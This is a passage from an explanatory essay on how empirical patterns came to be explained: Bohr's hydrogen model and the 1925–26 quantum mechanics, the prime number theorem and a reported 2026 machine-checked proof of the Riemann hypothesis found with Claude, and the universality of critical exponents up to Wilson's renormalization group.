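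Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, made two main assumptions. First, the electron has certain permitted orbits, which he called stationary states, in which it obeys ordinary mechanics but emits no light. Second, when the electron passes from one state to another, it emits light of a single frequency ν, and the energy it loses equals hν. The h is Planck's constant, which Max Planck had introduced in 1900 to explain the light from hot bodies.

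Let the electron have mass mₑ, charge −e and speed v, on a circle of radius r around a nucleus of charge e. In the units Bohr used, the attraction is e²/r². Then:

1. mₑv²/r = e²/r², because the attraction has to supply the acceleration v²/r of circular motion.
2. The energy is E = ½mₑv² − e²/r. By step 1 the first part is e²/2r, so E = −e²/2r.
3. The permitted orbits are those with mₑvr = nh/2π, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The quantity mₑvr is the electron's angular momentum.
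4. Steps 1 and 3 together give r = n²h²/(4π²mₑe²).
5. Putting this into step 2 gives E = −2π²mₑe⁴/(n²h²).
6. If the electron falls from state m to state n, then hν is the difference between the two energies, so

ν = (2π²mₑe⁴/h³) × (1/n² − 1/m²)

Dividing by the speed of light c turns frequency into wave number. The result is Rydberg's version of the formula, with

R = 2π²mₑe⁴/(h³c)

Bohr's theory expresses the fitted constant in terms of quantities that physicists had measured in other experiments. With the values available in 1913, Bohr got 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second for Rc, while the spectrum gave 3.290 × 10¹⁵. The 6 percent difference was within the uncertainty of e, mₑ and h. With the modern values in *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (Barley, Ruffing and Suslov, 2025), the same expression gives 3.290 × 10¹⁵.

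*The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927* (2016) objects that part of this success was inevitable. The only way to combine mₑ, e and h into an energy is mₑe⁴/h², so any theory built on these three quantities would contain it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't account for the factor 2π², which is about 20. A theory that got this factor wrong would have missed the measured value by a large margin.

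The factor depends on step 3, and Bohr's reasons for that step are less independent of the spectrum than they appear in the simple derivation. In his more careful version, he supposed that the energy needed to remove the electron equals f(n) × hω, where ω is the number of revolutions per second and f is unknown. He then took the form of f from the formula he wanted to explain, writing that f(n) must equal a constant times n "in order to get an expression of the same form as the Balmer series".

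Bohr derived the constant, k, rather than fitting it. He expected ordinary electrodynamics to become correct for very large orbits, so the frequency of the light would equal the electron's frequency of revolution. When the electron drops from a large orbit to the next one down, his equations make the ratio of these two frequencies 2k. The ratio has to be 1, so k is ½, which is equivalent to step 3. His account therefore fully passes the second of the four tests, unlike Newton's account of Kepler's third law, but only partly passes the first.

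Bohr's explanation also helped show where the formula would stop working in practice. Astronomers had counted 33 lines of Balmer's series in the light of some stars, while laboratory tubes showed only 12. The diameter of an orbit grows as n². At n = 33 it is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ cm, the average distance between molecules in a gas at about 0.02 mm of mercury. At higher pressures there is no room for an atom that large. Bohr thought that vacuum tubes might never emit the higher lines. This was too pessimistic. By the early 1920s Robert Wood had photographed the series up to its twentieth line, though he used an unusually long tube.

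Bohr also explained why R is the same for every element. When one electron is far from the rest of a neutral atom, the nucleus and the other electrons together attract it almost exactly as a hydrogen nucleus would.

The theory also gave series ending at n = 1, 4 and 5, which nobody had seen in 1913. Theodore Lyman reported the n = 1 series in 1914. In 1922 Brackett found two lines of the n = 4 series at 4.05 and 2.63 thousandths of a millimetre, which match the formula to two decimal places. August Pfund found the n = 5 series in 1924. These series are good evidence for the formula but weak evidence for Bohr's theory, because anyone using Rydberg's version of the formula could have predicted them.

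### The helium test

Helium gave better evidence. In the 1890s Edward Pickering published unfamiliar lines that Williamina Fleming had found in the spectrum of the star ζ Puppis. The lines fit Balmer's formula if half-integers replaced some of its whole numbers, and astronomers attributed them to an unusual form of hydrogen. In 1912 Alfred Fowler produced the same lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium, but not in one with hydrogen alone.

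Bohr attributed them to helium atoms that have lost one of their two electrons. The remaining electron circles a nucleus of charge 2e, so e⁴ in the formula becomes 4e⁴, and

1/λ = 4R × (1/4² − 1/m²) = R × (1/2² − 1/(m/2)²)

So the half-integers were whole numbers that people had divided by two. Evan Evans, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory, soon reported experiments that supported Bohr.

Fowler objected that Bohr's formula makes the constant for helium exactly 4 times that for hydrogen, while the measured ratio was 4.0016, according to the American Institute of Physics's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*. This was a good objection because spectroscopic measurements were accurate enough to make the discrepancy serious.

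Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, when in fact the electron and the nucleus both move around their common centre of gravity. Newton had corrected Kepler's third law for the same reason. If the nucleus has mass M, we should replace mₑ with the reduced mass,

mₑM/(mₑ + M)

A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times. The ratio becomes

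4 × (1 + 1/1836)/(1 + 1/7294) = 4.00163

Bohr got this result without adding an adjustable number. Fowler accepted it, and when Einstein heard of it he said, "The theory of Bohr must then be right."

The correction also implied that every second line of the helium series should lie very close to a hydrogen line, but not exactly on it. Near hydrogen's red line, for example, the separation should be about 2.7 Å. Kragh (2010), in *The Early Reception of Bohr's Atomic Theory (1913-1915)*, reports that Evans wrote in late 1914 that the absence of these lines would prove the theory incorrect. He looked for them and found them. Balmer's formula could not have predicted any of this, so Bohr's account passes the fourth test.

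### Rules without reasons

Many physicists accepted Bohr's results but were unhappy with his assumptions. Kragh quotes James Jeans, who said at a meeting in September 1913 that the only justification for them was "the very weighty one of success". Hendrik Lorentz asked at the same meeting how the atom could be explained mechanically, and Bohr admitted that this part of the theory was incomplete. Paul Ehrenfest wrote that Bohr's work had driven him to despair.

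Rutherford made the most specific complaint after reading Bohr's manuscript in March 1913. In Bohr's model, the frequency of the light depends on both the electron's starting state and its final state. Rutherford objected that the electron would seem to have to know where it was going to stop before it began to emit light.

Bohr was open about these difficulties. He wrote in 1913 that there could be "no question of a mechanical foundation" for his calculations. In *On the Spectrum of Hydrogen*, Bohr (1914) told the Physical Society of Copenhagen that physicists stood almost entirely on "virgin ground", and that for now new assumptions need only avoid contradicting experiment. He used ordinary mechanics to calculate the orbits and then set aside ordinary electrodynamics so that the orbits would be stable, but neither theory explained the whole numbers.

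The theory also had trouble with more complicated atoms. Arnold Sommerfeld extended the rules to elliptical orbits and obtained an accurate formula for the fine splitting of hydrogen's lines, but neutral helium, which has two electrons, remained a problem until physicists gave up Bohr's theory. They needed rules that would apply to any system and would yield the hydrogen orbits or something in their place.

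### Matrices

In July 1925 Werner Heisenberg stopped trying to describe electron orbits, which nobody could observe. Each spectral line corresponds to a pair of states, so he replaced the electron's position with a square table of numbers with one entry, x(n, m), for each pair.

He then had to decide how to multiply two such tables. Ritz's principle restricts the choice. The frequency for the step from n to k plus the frequency for the step from k to m equals the frequency for going directly from n to m, so an entry for n and m should be built from products of entries for the two smaller steps:

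(xy)(n, m) = the sum over all k of x(n, k) × y(k, m)

With this rule, xy and yx are generally different. *Understanding Heisenberg's 'Magical' Paper of July 1925* describes how this unsettled Heisenberg, although it turned out to be the essential new idea. His professor in Göttingen, Max Born, recognised the rule as matrix multiplication, which Heisenberg had never learned. Born and his student Pascual Jordan then stated the difference exactly. If x is position and p is momentum,

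xp − px = ih/2π

where i is the square root of −1. *Quantization is a mystery* (2012) credits Jordan with the first proof of this relation. It takes the place of step 3 in Bohr's derivation, but it is not restricted to circular orbits or to hydrogen. The equations of motion keep their classical form. *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized* (2023) puts this by saying that Heisenberg altered the kinematics of the old theory, meaning the way it represents position and velocity, and left the dynamics alone.

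Wolfgang Pauli applied the new mechanics to hydrogen in January 1926. He began with a fact about planets. Under an inverse-square force an ellipse does not turn, so an arrow from the Sun towards the planet's nearest point always keeps its direction. If we call this arrow A and make its length equal to the eccentricity of the ellipse, which measures how far it departs from a circle, then for an electron with energy E and angular momentum L,

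A² = 1 + (2E/mₑe⁴) × L²

Pauli found the matrix version of this equation. Because the order of multiplication matters, an extra term appears. Writing ħ for h/2π,

A² = 1 + (2E/mₑe⁴) × (L² + ħ²)

We can rearrange this as

−mₑe⁴/2E = L² + K² + ħ²

where K² is A² multiplied by −mₑe⁴/2E. The multiplication rules for L and K allow the right-hand side to be only ħ², 4ħ², 9ħ² and so on, which is n²ħ². Solving for E gives −2π²mₑe⁴/(n²h²), the same energies as in Bohr's step 5. This time there are no orbits in the calculation, and nobody has to choose the whole numbers, because they follow from the algebra.

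### Waves

Pauli's paper reached its journal ten days before Erwin Schrödinger's, according to *An Invitation to Algebraic Methods in Quantum Theory* (2026), and five days before a third solution by Paul Dirac. Schrödinger started from Louis de Broglie's idea that matter behaves like a wave. He described the electron by a function ψ that has a value at every point in space and satisfies

∇²ψ + (8π²mₑ/h²) × (E + e²/r) × ψ = 0

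Here ∇²ψ measures how sharply ψ curves. Schrödinger required ψ to be finite everywhere. When E is negative, the electron is bound to the nucleus, and the equation has finite solutions only at certain energies, much as a guitar string fixed at both ends can vibrate only at certain frequencies.

The simplest solution is easy to check. Suppose that ψ = exp(−r/a), which is largest at the nucleus and fades in every direction. Then ∇²ψ = (1/a² − 2/ar)ψ. The terms containing 1/r must cancel, which requires

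a = h²/(4π²mₑe²)

This is the radius of Bohr's smallest orbit. The remaining terms give E = −2π²mₑe⁴/h², which is Bohr's energy for n = 1. The other solutions give the energies for n = 2, 3 and so on.

The solution also shows that Bohr was wrong about the atom's lowest state. He had the electron circling the nucleus with angular momentum h/2π, but the function exp(−r/a) is the same in all directions, so its angular momentum is zero. Bohr's energies were correct although one of the assumptions behind them was false. This is why 1926 is the better date for the explanation of the spectrum, even though Bohr's account had done so well on the tests.

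The two new theories looked completely different, but in April 1926 Pauli wrote to Jordan that they always gave the same energies. According to *Wolfgang Pauli and Modern Physics* (2008), he showed that Schrödinger's functions can be used to construct matrices that satisfy the Göttingen equations. Schrödinger proved the connection independently.

Schrödinger's equation was still an assumption. *Schroedinger discovery of wave mechanics* notes that he admitted in his second paper that the justification in his first was unintelligible. He had also used what he knew about hydrogen to choose the equation, dropping an earlier relativistic version because it gave the wrong fine splitting of the lines. On the first test, his account is therefore not entirely free of fitting either, but it does much better than Bohr's because the same equation, with a different term for the forces, applies to other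 systems. By April, Pauli had used it for vibrating and rotating bodies.

The equation also leaves out the fine splitting. Albert Michelson discovered in 1887 that hydrogen's red line is really two lines very close together, so Balmer's formula was slightly wrong. Schrödinger suspected that the equation was missing the electron's spin, and in 1928 Dirac found an equation that included both spin and relativity.

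### How much of the mathematics was new?

Bohr's 1913 explanation of the hydrogen spectrum depended on recent physical discoveries, namely Planck's constant and Rutherford's nucleus, but it needed no new mathematics. His derivation uses Newton's mechanics and some algebra, and anyone willing to make his assumptions could have done it in an afternoon.

The theories of 1925 and 1926 needed a new formalism, but most of its parts already existed. Mathematicians had been multiplying matrices since the nineteenth century. Pauli's arrow goes back to Jacob Hermann in the eighteenth century, according to *The hydrogen atom in electric and magnetic fields*, and Laplace had used it too. According to *Schrodinger's original quantum-mechanical solution for hydrogen* (2020), Schrödinger solved his equation with a method of Laplace's that he took from Ludwig Schlesinger's textbook on differential equations,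 and he thanked the mathematician Hermann Weyl for guidance.

Physicists sometimes didn't realise that useful mathematics was already available. *Schrodinger's Wave Mechanics* (2026) repeats a story that Born and Heisenberg asked David Hilbert about their matrices, and that he told them such matrices could arise from a differential equation with boundary conditions. Schrödinger's equation is of this kind. Pauli used the symmetries of four-dimensional space to solve the hydrogen problem, but realised this only later.

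The new idea was to represent position and momentum as infinite matrices and to make the value of xp − px a law of physics. Mathematicians had not yet made all of this rigorous, and Dirac's version also used a "delta function" that did not fit the accepted definition of a function.

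## How was the count of primes explained?

Unlike Kepler's laws and Balmer's formula, which needed a physical theory, a pattern among whole numbers needs a proof. The best-known case is the count of the primes, the whole numbers greater than 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, but so irregularly that nobody has a simple formula for the next one. Their average frequency is much easier to predict. Adrien-Marie Legendre published an estimate in 1798, and Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the pattern behind it 98 years later, in 1896.

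### Three estimates

Carl Friedrich Gauss found the pattern first. In 1792 or 1793, when he was about fifteen, he began counting the primes in successive blocks of a thousand numbers. He noticed that the share of primes near a number x is about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, ln x is 13.8, so about one number in fourteen is prime. Adding up these shares from 2 to x gives an estimate called the logarithmic integral:

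Li(x) = ∫₂ˣ dt/ln t

Gauss never published this and described it only in a letter of 1849. Legendre also worked from tables, and by 1808 had settled on x/(ln x − 1.08366). The 1.08366 is a free constant, like Balmer's 3645.6. A cruder estimate, x/ln x, applies the share of primes near x to all smaller numbers. It is too low because primes are more common among the smaller numbers.

| | Below one million | Below one billion |
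|---|---|---|
| True count | 78,498 | 50,847,534 |
| x/ln x | 72,382 | 48,254,942 |
| Legendre | 78,543 | 50,917,519 |
| Gauss, Li(x) | 78,627 | 50,849,234 |

Legendre's estimate is the most accurate of the three at one million. But at one billion its error is about 41 times as large as Gauss's, because Legendre had fitted his constant to much shorter tables.

Mathematicians write π(x) for the number of primes up to x (this π is unrelated to the circle constant). The prime number theorem states that π(x) divided by x/ln x approaches 1 as x grows. The ratio falls slowly, from 1.08 at one million to 1.05 at one billion. Dividing π(x) by any of the three estimates gives a ratio that approaches 1, so the theorem alone does not show which estimate is best. That depends on the size of their errors.

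### Chebyshev's bounds

Around 1850 Pafnuty Chebyshev proved that x/ln x is at least roughly right. A simplified version of his method starts from the whole number (2n)!/(n!)², which is less than 4ⁿ. Every prime between n and 2n divides this number, because it divides the numerator but not the denominator. If there are k such primes, their product is more than nᵏ, so nᵏ < 4ⁿ. It follows that k is less than 1.39 × n/ln n.

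Chebyshev used a more elaborate fraction to show that for large x the count lies between 0.92 and 1.11 times x/ln x. He also proved that if the ratio of the count to x/ln x has a limit, that limit must be 1, and that the best constant for Legendre's formula in the long run could only be 1, not 1.08366. But he could not prove that the ratio has a limit.

### From primes to zeros

The proof of 1896 came from a sum that Leonhard Euler had studied in the eighteenth century:

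ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This is the zeta function. The sum has a finite total whenever s is greater than 1, and for s = 2 it is about 1.645. As Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains, Euler found that the same number is a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

The factor for 2 equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ and so on, and the factor for 3 is the same sum with powers of 3. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying all the factors produces each term of the original sum once. Anything we learn about ζ is therefore information about the primes.

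In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended ζ(s) to every complex number s except 1, where it becomes infinite. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, but these zeros hardly matter here. It also equals zero at infinitely many other points, whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. The first of these above the real axis is at about ½ + 14.13i.

Riemann saw that these zeros determine the count of primes exactly. The formula is simplest for a weighted count, ψ(x), which adds ln p for every prime p up to x and again for every higher power of p up to x. The prime number theorem is equivalent to the statement that ψ(x)/x approaches 1. Hans von Mangoldt proved in 1895 that

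ψ(x) = x − (the sum of x^ρ/ρ over the zeros ρ) − ln 2π − ½ ln(1 − 1/x²)

The leading x comes from the point s = 1, where ζ is infinite. The last two terms are tiny, so nearly all of the error comes from the zeros. For a zero ρ = β + iγ, x^ρ has size x^β, and γ affects only how quickly it oscillates as x grows. Each zero and its mirror image β − iγ together add a wave. For the first pair, which has β = ½, the wave is at most about 141 high when x is one million.

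A zero with β = 1 would add a wave whose height is a fixed fraction of x. Then ψ(x)/x would oscillate forever, and the prime number theorem would be false. If every β is less than 1, each wave becomes negligible compared with x as x grows. Because there are infinitely many waves, Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin also had to show that the sum of the waves is negligible too. The theorem then followed from the absence of zeros with real part 1.

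The neatest argument that this line has no zeros is a simplification that Franz Mertens published in 1898. It begins with a fact about any angle θ:

3 + 4 cos θ + cos 2θ = 2(1 + cos θ)² ≥ 0

Applying this to every prime in Euler's product, with θ = t ln p, gives for any σ greater than 1

ζ(σ)³ × |ζ(σ + it)|⁴ × |ζ(σ + 2it)| ≥ 1

Now suppose ζ has a zero at 1 + it, and let σ be 1 + d for a very small d. As d approaches 0, the first factor grows like 1/d³, the second shrinks at least as fast as d⁴, and the third stays finite. The product therefore approaches 0, which is impossible because it can never be less than 1. In terms of the primes, a zero at 1 + it would require cos(t ln p) to be close to −1 for nearly all of them. Then cos(2t ln p) would be close to +1, which would make ζ infinite at 1 + 2it, but ζ is infinite only at 1.

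De la Vallée Poussin also used the approach in this proof to show that primes ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9 are equally common in the long run, and that the same holds for the corresponding final digits in every other base. Riemann's work also explains why Gauss's estimate is slightly too high. Li(x) estimates a count that includes the square of a prime as half a prime, its cube as a third, and so on. Subtracting these extra contributions gives 78,527 at one million, which is off by 29, and reduces the error at one billion from 1,700 to 79.

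The zeros also show that an unbroken run of examples can mislead. Li(x) is larger than the true count in every case computed so far, but in 1914 John Littlewood proved that the order reverses infinitely often. Nobody has found a specific x where this happens, and the first is probably near 10³¹⁶.

### Proofs without complex numbers

It seems odd that a theorem about counting should depend on complex numbers. In 1921 G. H. Hardy thought it extraordinarily unlikely that anyone would find an "elementary" proof, meaning one that avoids complex analysis but need not be easy. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published such proofs in 1949.

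They both relied on a formula that Selberg had found the year before. For primes p and q,

(the sum of (ln p)² for p ≤ x) + (the sum of ln p × ln q for pq ≤ x) ≈ 2x ln x

with an error no larger than a fixed multiple of x. It counts primes together with products of two primes, and this combined count is regular enough for elementary methods. A surplus of primes near x has to balance shortages at smaller numbers, near x/2, x/3, x/5 and so on. Erdős used the formula to show that, however small a percentage one chooses, there is always a prime between x and x plus that percentage once x is large enough. Selberg then used this result to complete the first proof. The two men fell out over how to share the credit and published separately.

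Complex analysis was therefore sufficient but not necessary to prove the theorem. It also wasn't entirely new in 1896, since Augustin-Louis Cauchy had developed much of it decades earlier.

I think most number theorists would agree that the analytic proof is the better explanation, even though it needs more machinery. It identifies where the error comes from. The elementary proofs do not, though later versions gave weaker limits on the error. The prime number theorem also implies that the zeta function has no zeros on the line with real part 1, so even a proof that doesn't use the zeros, like Selberg and Erdős's, establishes this fact about them. Someone who thinks that facts about whole numbers should have reasons about whole numbers may still prefer the elementary proof. It is fairly general too, since Selberg soon extended it to primes with a given last digit.

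### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is Riemann's suspicion that all the zeros with real parts between 0 and 1 have a real part of exactly ½. He set the problem aside after some quick attempts because it seemed "unnecessary for the immediate goal of my study", according to a translation in *proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

If the hypothesis is true, no wave in the formula for ψ(x) grows faster than √x. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the error of the logarithmic integral would then always be less than about (√x × ln x)/25, once x is above a few thousand. This limit is about 550 at one million and 26,000 at one billion, so roughly the first half of the estimate's digits must be right. Without the hypothesis, nobody could rule out an error that grows like x^0.999. A single zero to the right of ½ would make the error much larger than √x for some values of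 x.

The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis was very strong even without a proof. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (February 2026) reported a method that uses only the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 to approximate the first fifty zeros, with errors from about 10⁻³ down to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The approximations provably lie on the line with real part ½, but proving the hypothesis this way would still require showing that they converge to the true zeros as more primes are included.

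On 20 November 2026, 167 years after Riemann's paper, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library had confirmed that it proves the library's existing statement of the hypothesis, and had run it through several independently written checkers. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for the functions that describe primes with a given last digit and similar classes.

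*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. For stretches of numbers from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes, a weighted sum over primes never rises much above √x.
2. A zero to the right of ½ would make the sum rise higher than that somewhere in these stretches, so there are no such zeros.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line with real part ½, so there are none to its left either.

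Steps 2 and 3 use well-understood mathematics and continue Riemann's approach. Almost all of the difficulty is in step 1, which uses a chain of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge says the argument descends from one Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, and credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain.

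### Proved but not yet understood

Alpöge released no written version for people to read. He first gave the proof's length as more than 250,000 pages, but later said that was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000. Alpöge admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and he expected others to simplify it greatly. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

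Work on simplifying the proof began at once. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that it passed every check, and offers a 265-page guide to the original in the style of ordinary number theory. But the guide reduces step 1 to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. So far, the readable accounts explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the bound, but not why the bound holds.

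The Lean code should still count as a proof, because its conclusion follows from the axioms whether or not anyone understands the argument. Some critics would not call it one. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede point out that mathematicians have traditionally needed to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true in order to prove it, and that a proof lets readers check the result without trusting anyone else. They describe well what is missing, but dozens of people have compiled the code for themselves.

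The proof even does well on the tests for mathematical patterns. It has no gaps, its conditions are exact, and its method proves more than the hypothesis. Yet specialists cannot say why its central estimate is true. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that the proof also confirms hundreds of results that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis. Those results are valuable, but any proof of the hypothesis would have confirmed them, so they are not evidence that this one is explanatory.

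In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". Finding the right proof may take a while, since the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

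Many people had hoped that the hypothesis would force mathematicians to invent something new. Connes called it "a great motivation to uncover and explore new parts of the mathematical world" in *An essay on the Riemann Hypothesis*. The 2026 proof contains new ideas, but the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres also cites, says that it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Much of what the proof needed was already in the literature, but nobody had known how to put it together.

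## Why do different materials behave alike at critical points?

Kepler's laws, Balmer's formula and the prime number theorem each describe one kind of thing, but near a critical point, many unrelated materials follow the same formula with the same exponent. Measurements suggested this around 1900, and in 1945 Edward Guggenheim showed it for seven fluids. Kenneth Wilson did not publish the accepted explanation until 1971.

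### Critical points and exponents

At normal pressure water boils at 100 °C, and the liquid is about 1,600 times as dense as the steam. Under higher pressure water boils at a higher temperature, and the two densities are closer together. At 374 °C and 218 atmospheres the two densities become equal. This is water's critical point, and beyond it there is no distinction between liquid and vapour.

Something similar happens to a magnet. As iron gets hotter, the magnetisation it keeps without an outside field shrinks, reaching zero at about 770 °C. In 1895, Pierre Curie pointed out an analogy between how magnetisation depends on temperature and magnetic field and how a fluid's density depends on temperature and pressure (Ising, Folk and colleagues, 2017, *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model*).

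Just below the critical temperature T_c, the gap between the two densities follows a power law:

liquid density − vapour density = constant × (T_c − T)^β

A magnet's magnetisation follows a law of the same form. The power β is a critical exponent. When the temperature comes a thousand times closer to T_c, the gap becomes about 32 times smaller if β is 1/2, but only 10 times smaller if β is 1/3.

Another exponent, ν, describes fluctuations. A fluid near its critical point contains patches that are more or less dense than average. Their typical size, the correlation length ξ, grows as 1/|T − T_c|^ν. The large patches scatter light, which turns a clear fluid milky near its critical point.

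### One half or one third

The accepted theories gave β = 1/2. Johannes van der Waals published one for fluids in 1873, and Pierre Weiss later produced a similar one for magnets. Physicists call them mean-field theories because they replace the fluctuating forces on each particle with an average.

The calculation is shortest in the Ising model, a simplified magnet that Wilhelm Lenz proposed in 1920 and gave to his student Ernst Ising. Each point of a grid has a spin σ, which is either +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins have less energy when they are equal. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

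exp(K × the sum of σσ′ over all neighbouring pairs)

The coupling K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature, so a large K means a cold magnet. The magnetisation m is the average spin. The model also describes a fluid if +1 stands for a dense cell and −1 for a low-density one.

Mean-field theory treats the model as follows:

1. A single spin in a magnetic field h has the average value tanh h.
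2. Give the spin z neighbours and replace each of them with the average m. They act on the spin like a field of zKm, so m = tanh(zKm).
3. For small x, tanh x is about x − x³/3. So either m = 0 or m² ≈ 3(zK − 1).
4. The second solution exists only when zK is more than 1, so zK = T_c/T. Just below T_c, m is therefore proportional to √(T_c − T).

Mean-field theory predicts the same exponent whatever the magnet is made of. In 1937 Lev Landau showed that this exponent also follows for a very wide range of other transitions. The theory could therefore explain why unrelated substances have the same exponent, but the value it predicted was wrong.

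Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, reports that van der Waals himself found that β = 1/3 fit Thomas Andrews's measurements quite well, while β = 1/2, the value his theory predicts, did not. J. E. Verschaffelt later collected data on almost every aspect of critical fluids and stressed that they contradicted van der Waals's theory. Guggenheim fitted data for seven fluids with β = 1/3. He wrote that van der Waals's equation was "of little or no value", but he kept the principle that fluids behave alike once their temperatures and densities are measured relative to the critical values.

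Few people worried about the discrepancy. According to Kadanoff, this was because no theory gave any exponent other than one half, so nobody had an alternative to work on. The discrepancy also shows up only in a small range of temperatures, which probably contributed.

Mean-field theory also had a theoretical problem. It predicts a sharp transition for just two spins, but a truly sharp transition requires an infinite system. For a finite number of spins, the sum over all arrangements is a finite sum of smooth terms, so it cannot change abruptly. Kadanoff's *Theories of Matter* (2010) describes a 1937 meeting in Amsterdam at which physicists could not agree whether statistical mechanics could account for sharp transitions at all. Hendrik Kramers, who chaired the meeting, put the question to a vote, which by one account was tied.

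### An exact counterexample

In 1924 Ising solved his model for spins along a line and found no magnetisation at any temperature above absolute zero. He suspected that the model would fail in higher dimensions too, according to *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (Duminil-Copin, 2022). Rudolf Peierls showed in 1936 that Ising was wrong. On a flat grid, a patch of −1 spins among +1 spins makes the arrangement less likely by a factor of e^(−2Kk), where k is the length of the patch's boundary. At most (k + 1) × 4ᵏ boundaries of that length surround any given spin. If K is large enough, the drop in likelihood outweighs the number of possible boundaries, and most spins stay at +1. On a line, a patch has only two ends, however long it is, so a long patch is no less likely than a short one.

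In 1944 Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model exactly for the case of no magnetic field. Mean-field theory predicts that the heat capacity jumps at T_c, but Onsager found that it grows logarithmically without limit as the temperature approaches T_c. His solution also implies that ν is 1, whereas mean-field theory gives 1/2. In 1952 C. N. Yang calculated the magnetisation and found β = 1/8.

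The accepted theory was now known to be wrong about a model in which every step could be checked, although one eighth is no closer than one half to the measured value, and real fluids are three-dimensional. A group at King's College London, led by Cyril Domb, next estimated the exponents in three dimensions by expanding quantities such as the magnetisation in powers of K. Different grids gave roughly the same exponents, which roughly agreed with experiment. Wegner (*In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff*, 2016) recalls that nobody understood the mechanism behind them.

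### Widom's scaling and Kadanoff's blocks

Benjamin Widom supplied a general formula in 1965. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature and h the magnetic field. At t = 0, the magnetisation varies as h^(1/δ), which defines another exponent. Widom proposed that no quantity has a natural size near the critical point, so only certain ratios matter. One way of writing his hypothesis is

m = t^β × f(h/t^(βδ))

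where f is an unknown function of one variable. If this is right, measurements of m/t^β at different temperatures should fall on the same curve when plotted against h/t^(βδ), apart from separate branches above and below T_c. Experiments on chromium tribromide and nickel agreed well with it.

The formula also connects the exponents. The susceptibility, the rate at which m responds to a small field, grows as 1/t^γ. Differentiating Widom's formula with respect to h gives γ = β(δ − 1). In two dimensions, where β = 1/8 and δ = 15, γ is 7/4.

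Widom also argued that the surface tension between liquid and vapour should vanish as t^(2ν). Van der Waals's theory gave a power of 1.5, but experiments gave between 1.22 and 1.27. Widom's argument gives 1.26 with the modern value of ν. By the four tests, this was a partial explanation, because Widom assumed the form of his equation and still needed experiments to find f and two of the exponents.

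Leo Kadanoff found a reason for Widom's formula in one week at Christmas 1965 and published it the next year. Kadanoff (2014), in *Innovations in Statistical Physics*, illustrates the argument with blocks of three by three spins. He replaces each block with a single spin that has the same sign as the majority. The new grid has a ninth as many spins, and its spacing is l = 3 times as large. Kadanoff then assumed that the block spins also follow an Ising model, with new values of t and h.

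A finite block cannot produce any abrupt change, so small values of t and h should simply be multiplied by constants:

t′ = l^y × t and h′ = l^x × h

The exponents follow from x and y. Coarse-graining does not change the correlation length in metres, but it makes it l times shorter in units of the grid spacing. So

(l^y × t)^(−ν) = t^(−ν)/l

which requires ν = 1/y. In d dimensions, similar arguments give β = (d − x)/y, γ = (2x − d)/y and, for the heat capacity, which grows as 1/t^α, α = 2 − d/y. Widom's relations between the exponents follow automatically.

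Kadanoff could not calculate x and y, and neither could anyone else for about six years. He also had no proof that block spins interact the same way as the original spins. In 1970 a conference report said the scaling laws were "in real trouble" because the measured exponents seemed to deviate slightly from them. Wegner, who was there, says physicists did not yet fully understand some complications in real materials, such as the magnetic forces between distant atoms.

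### Wilson's renormalization group

Combining spins into blocks creates new kinds of coupling, such as direct interactions between spins that are not neighbours or among four spins at once. Kadanoff had left these out. Wilson included every possible coupling and treated a material as a point in a space with one coordinate per coupling. Each coarse-graining step changes the couplings and so moves the point. After many steps, a material at its critical point arrives at a fixed point, which further steps leave unchanged.

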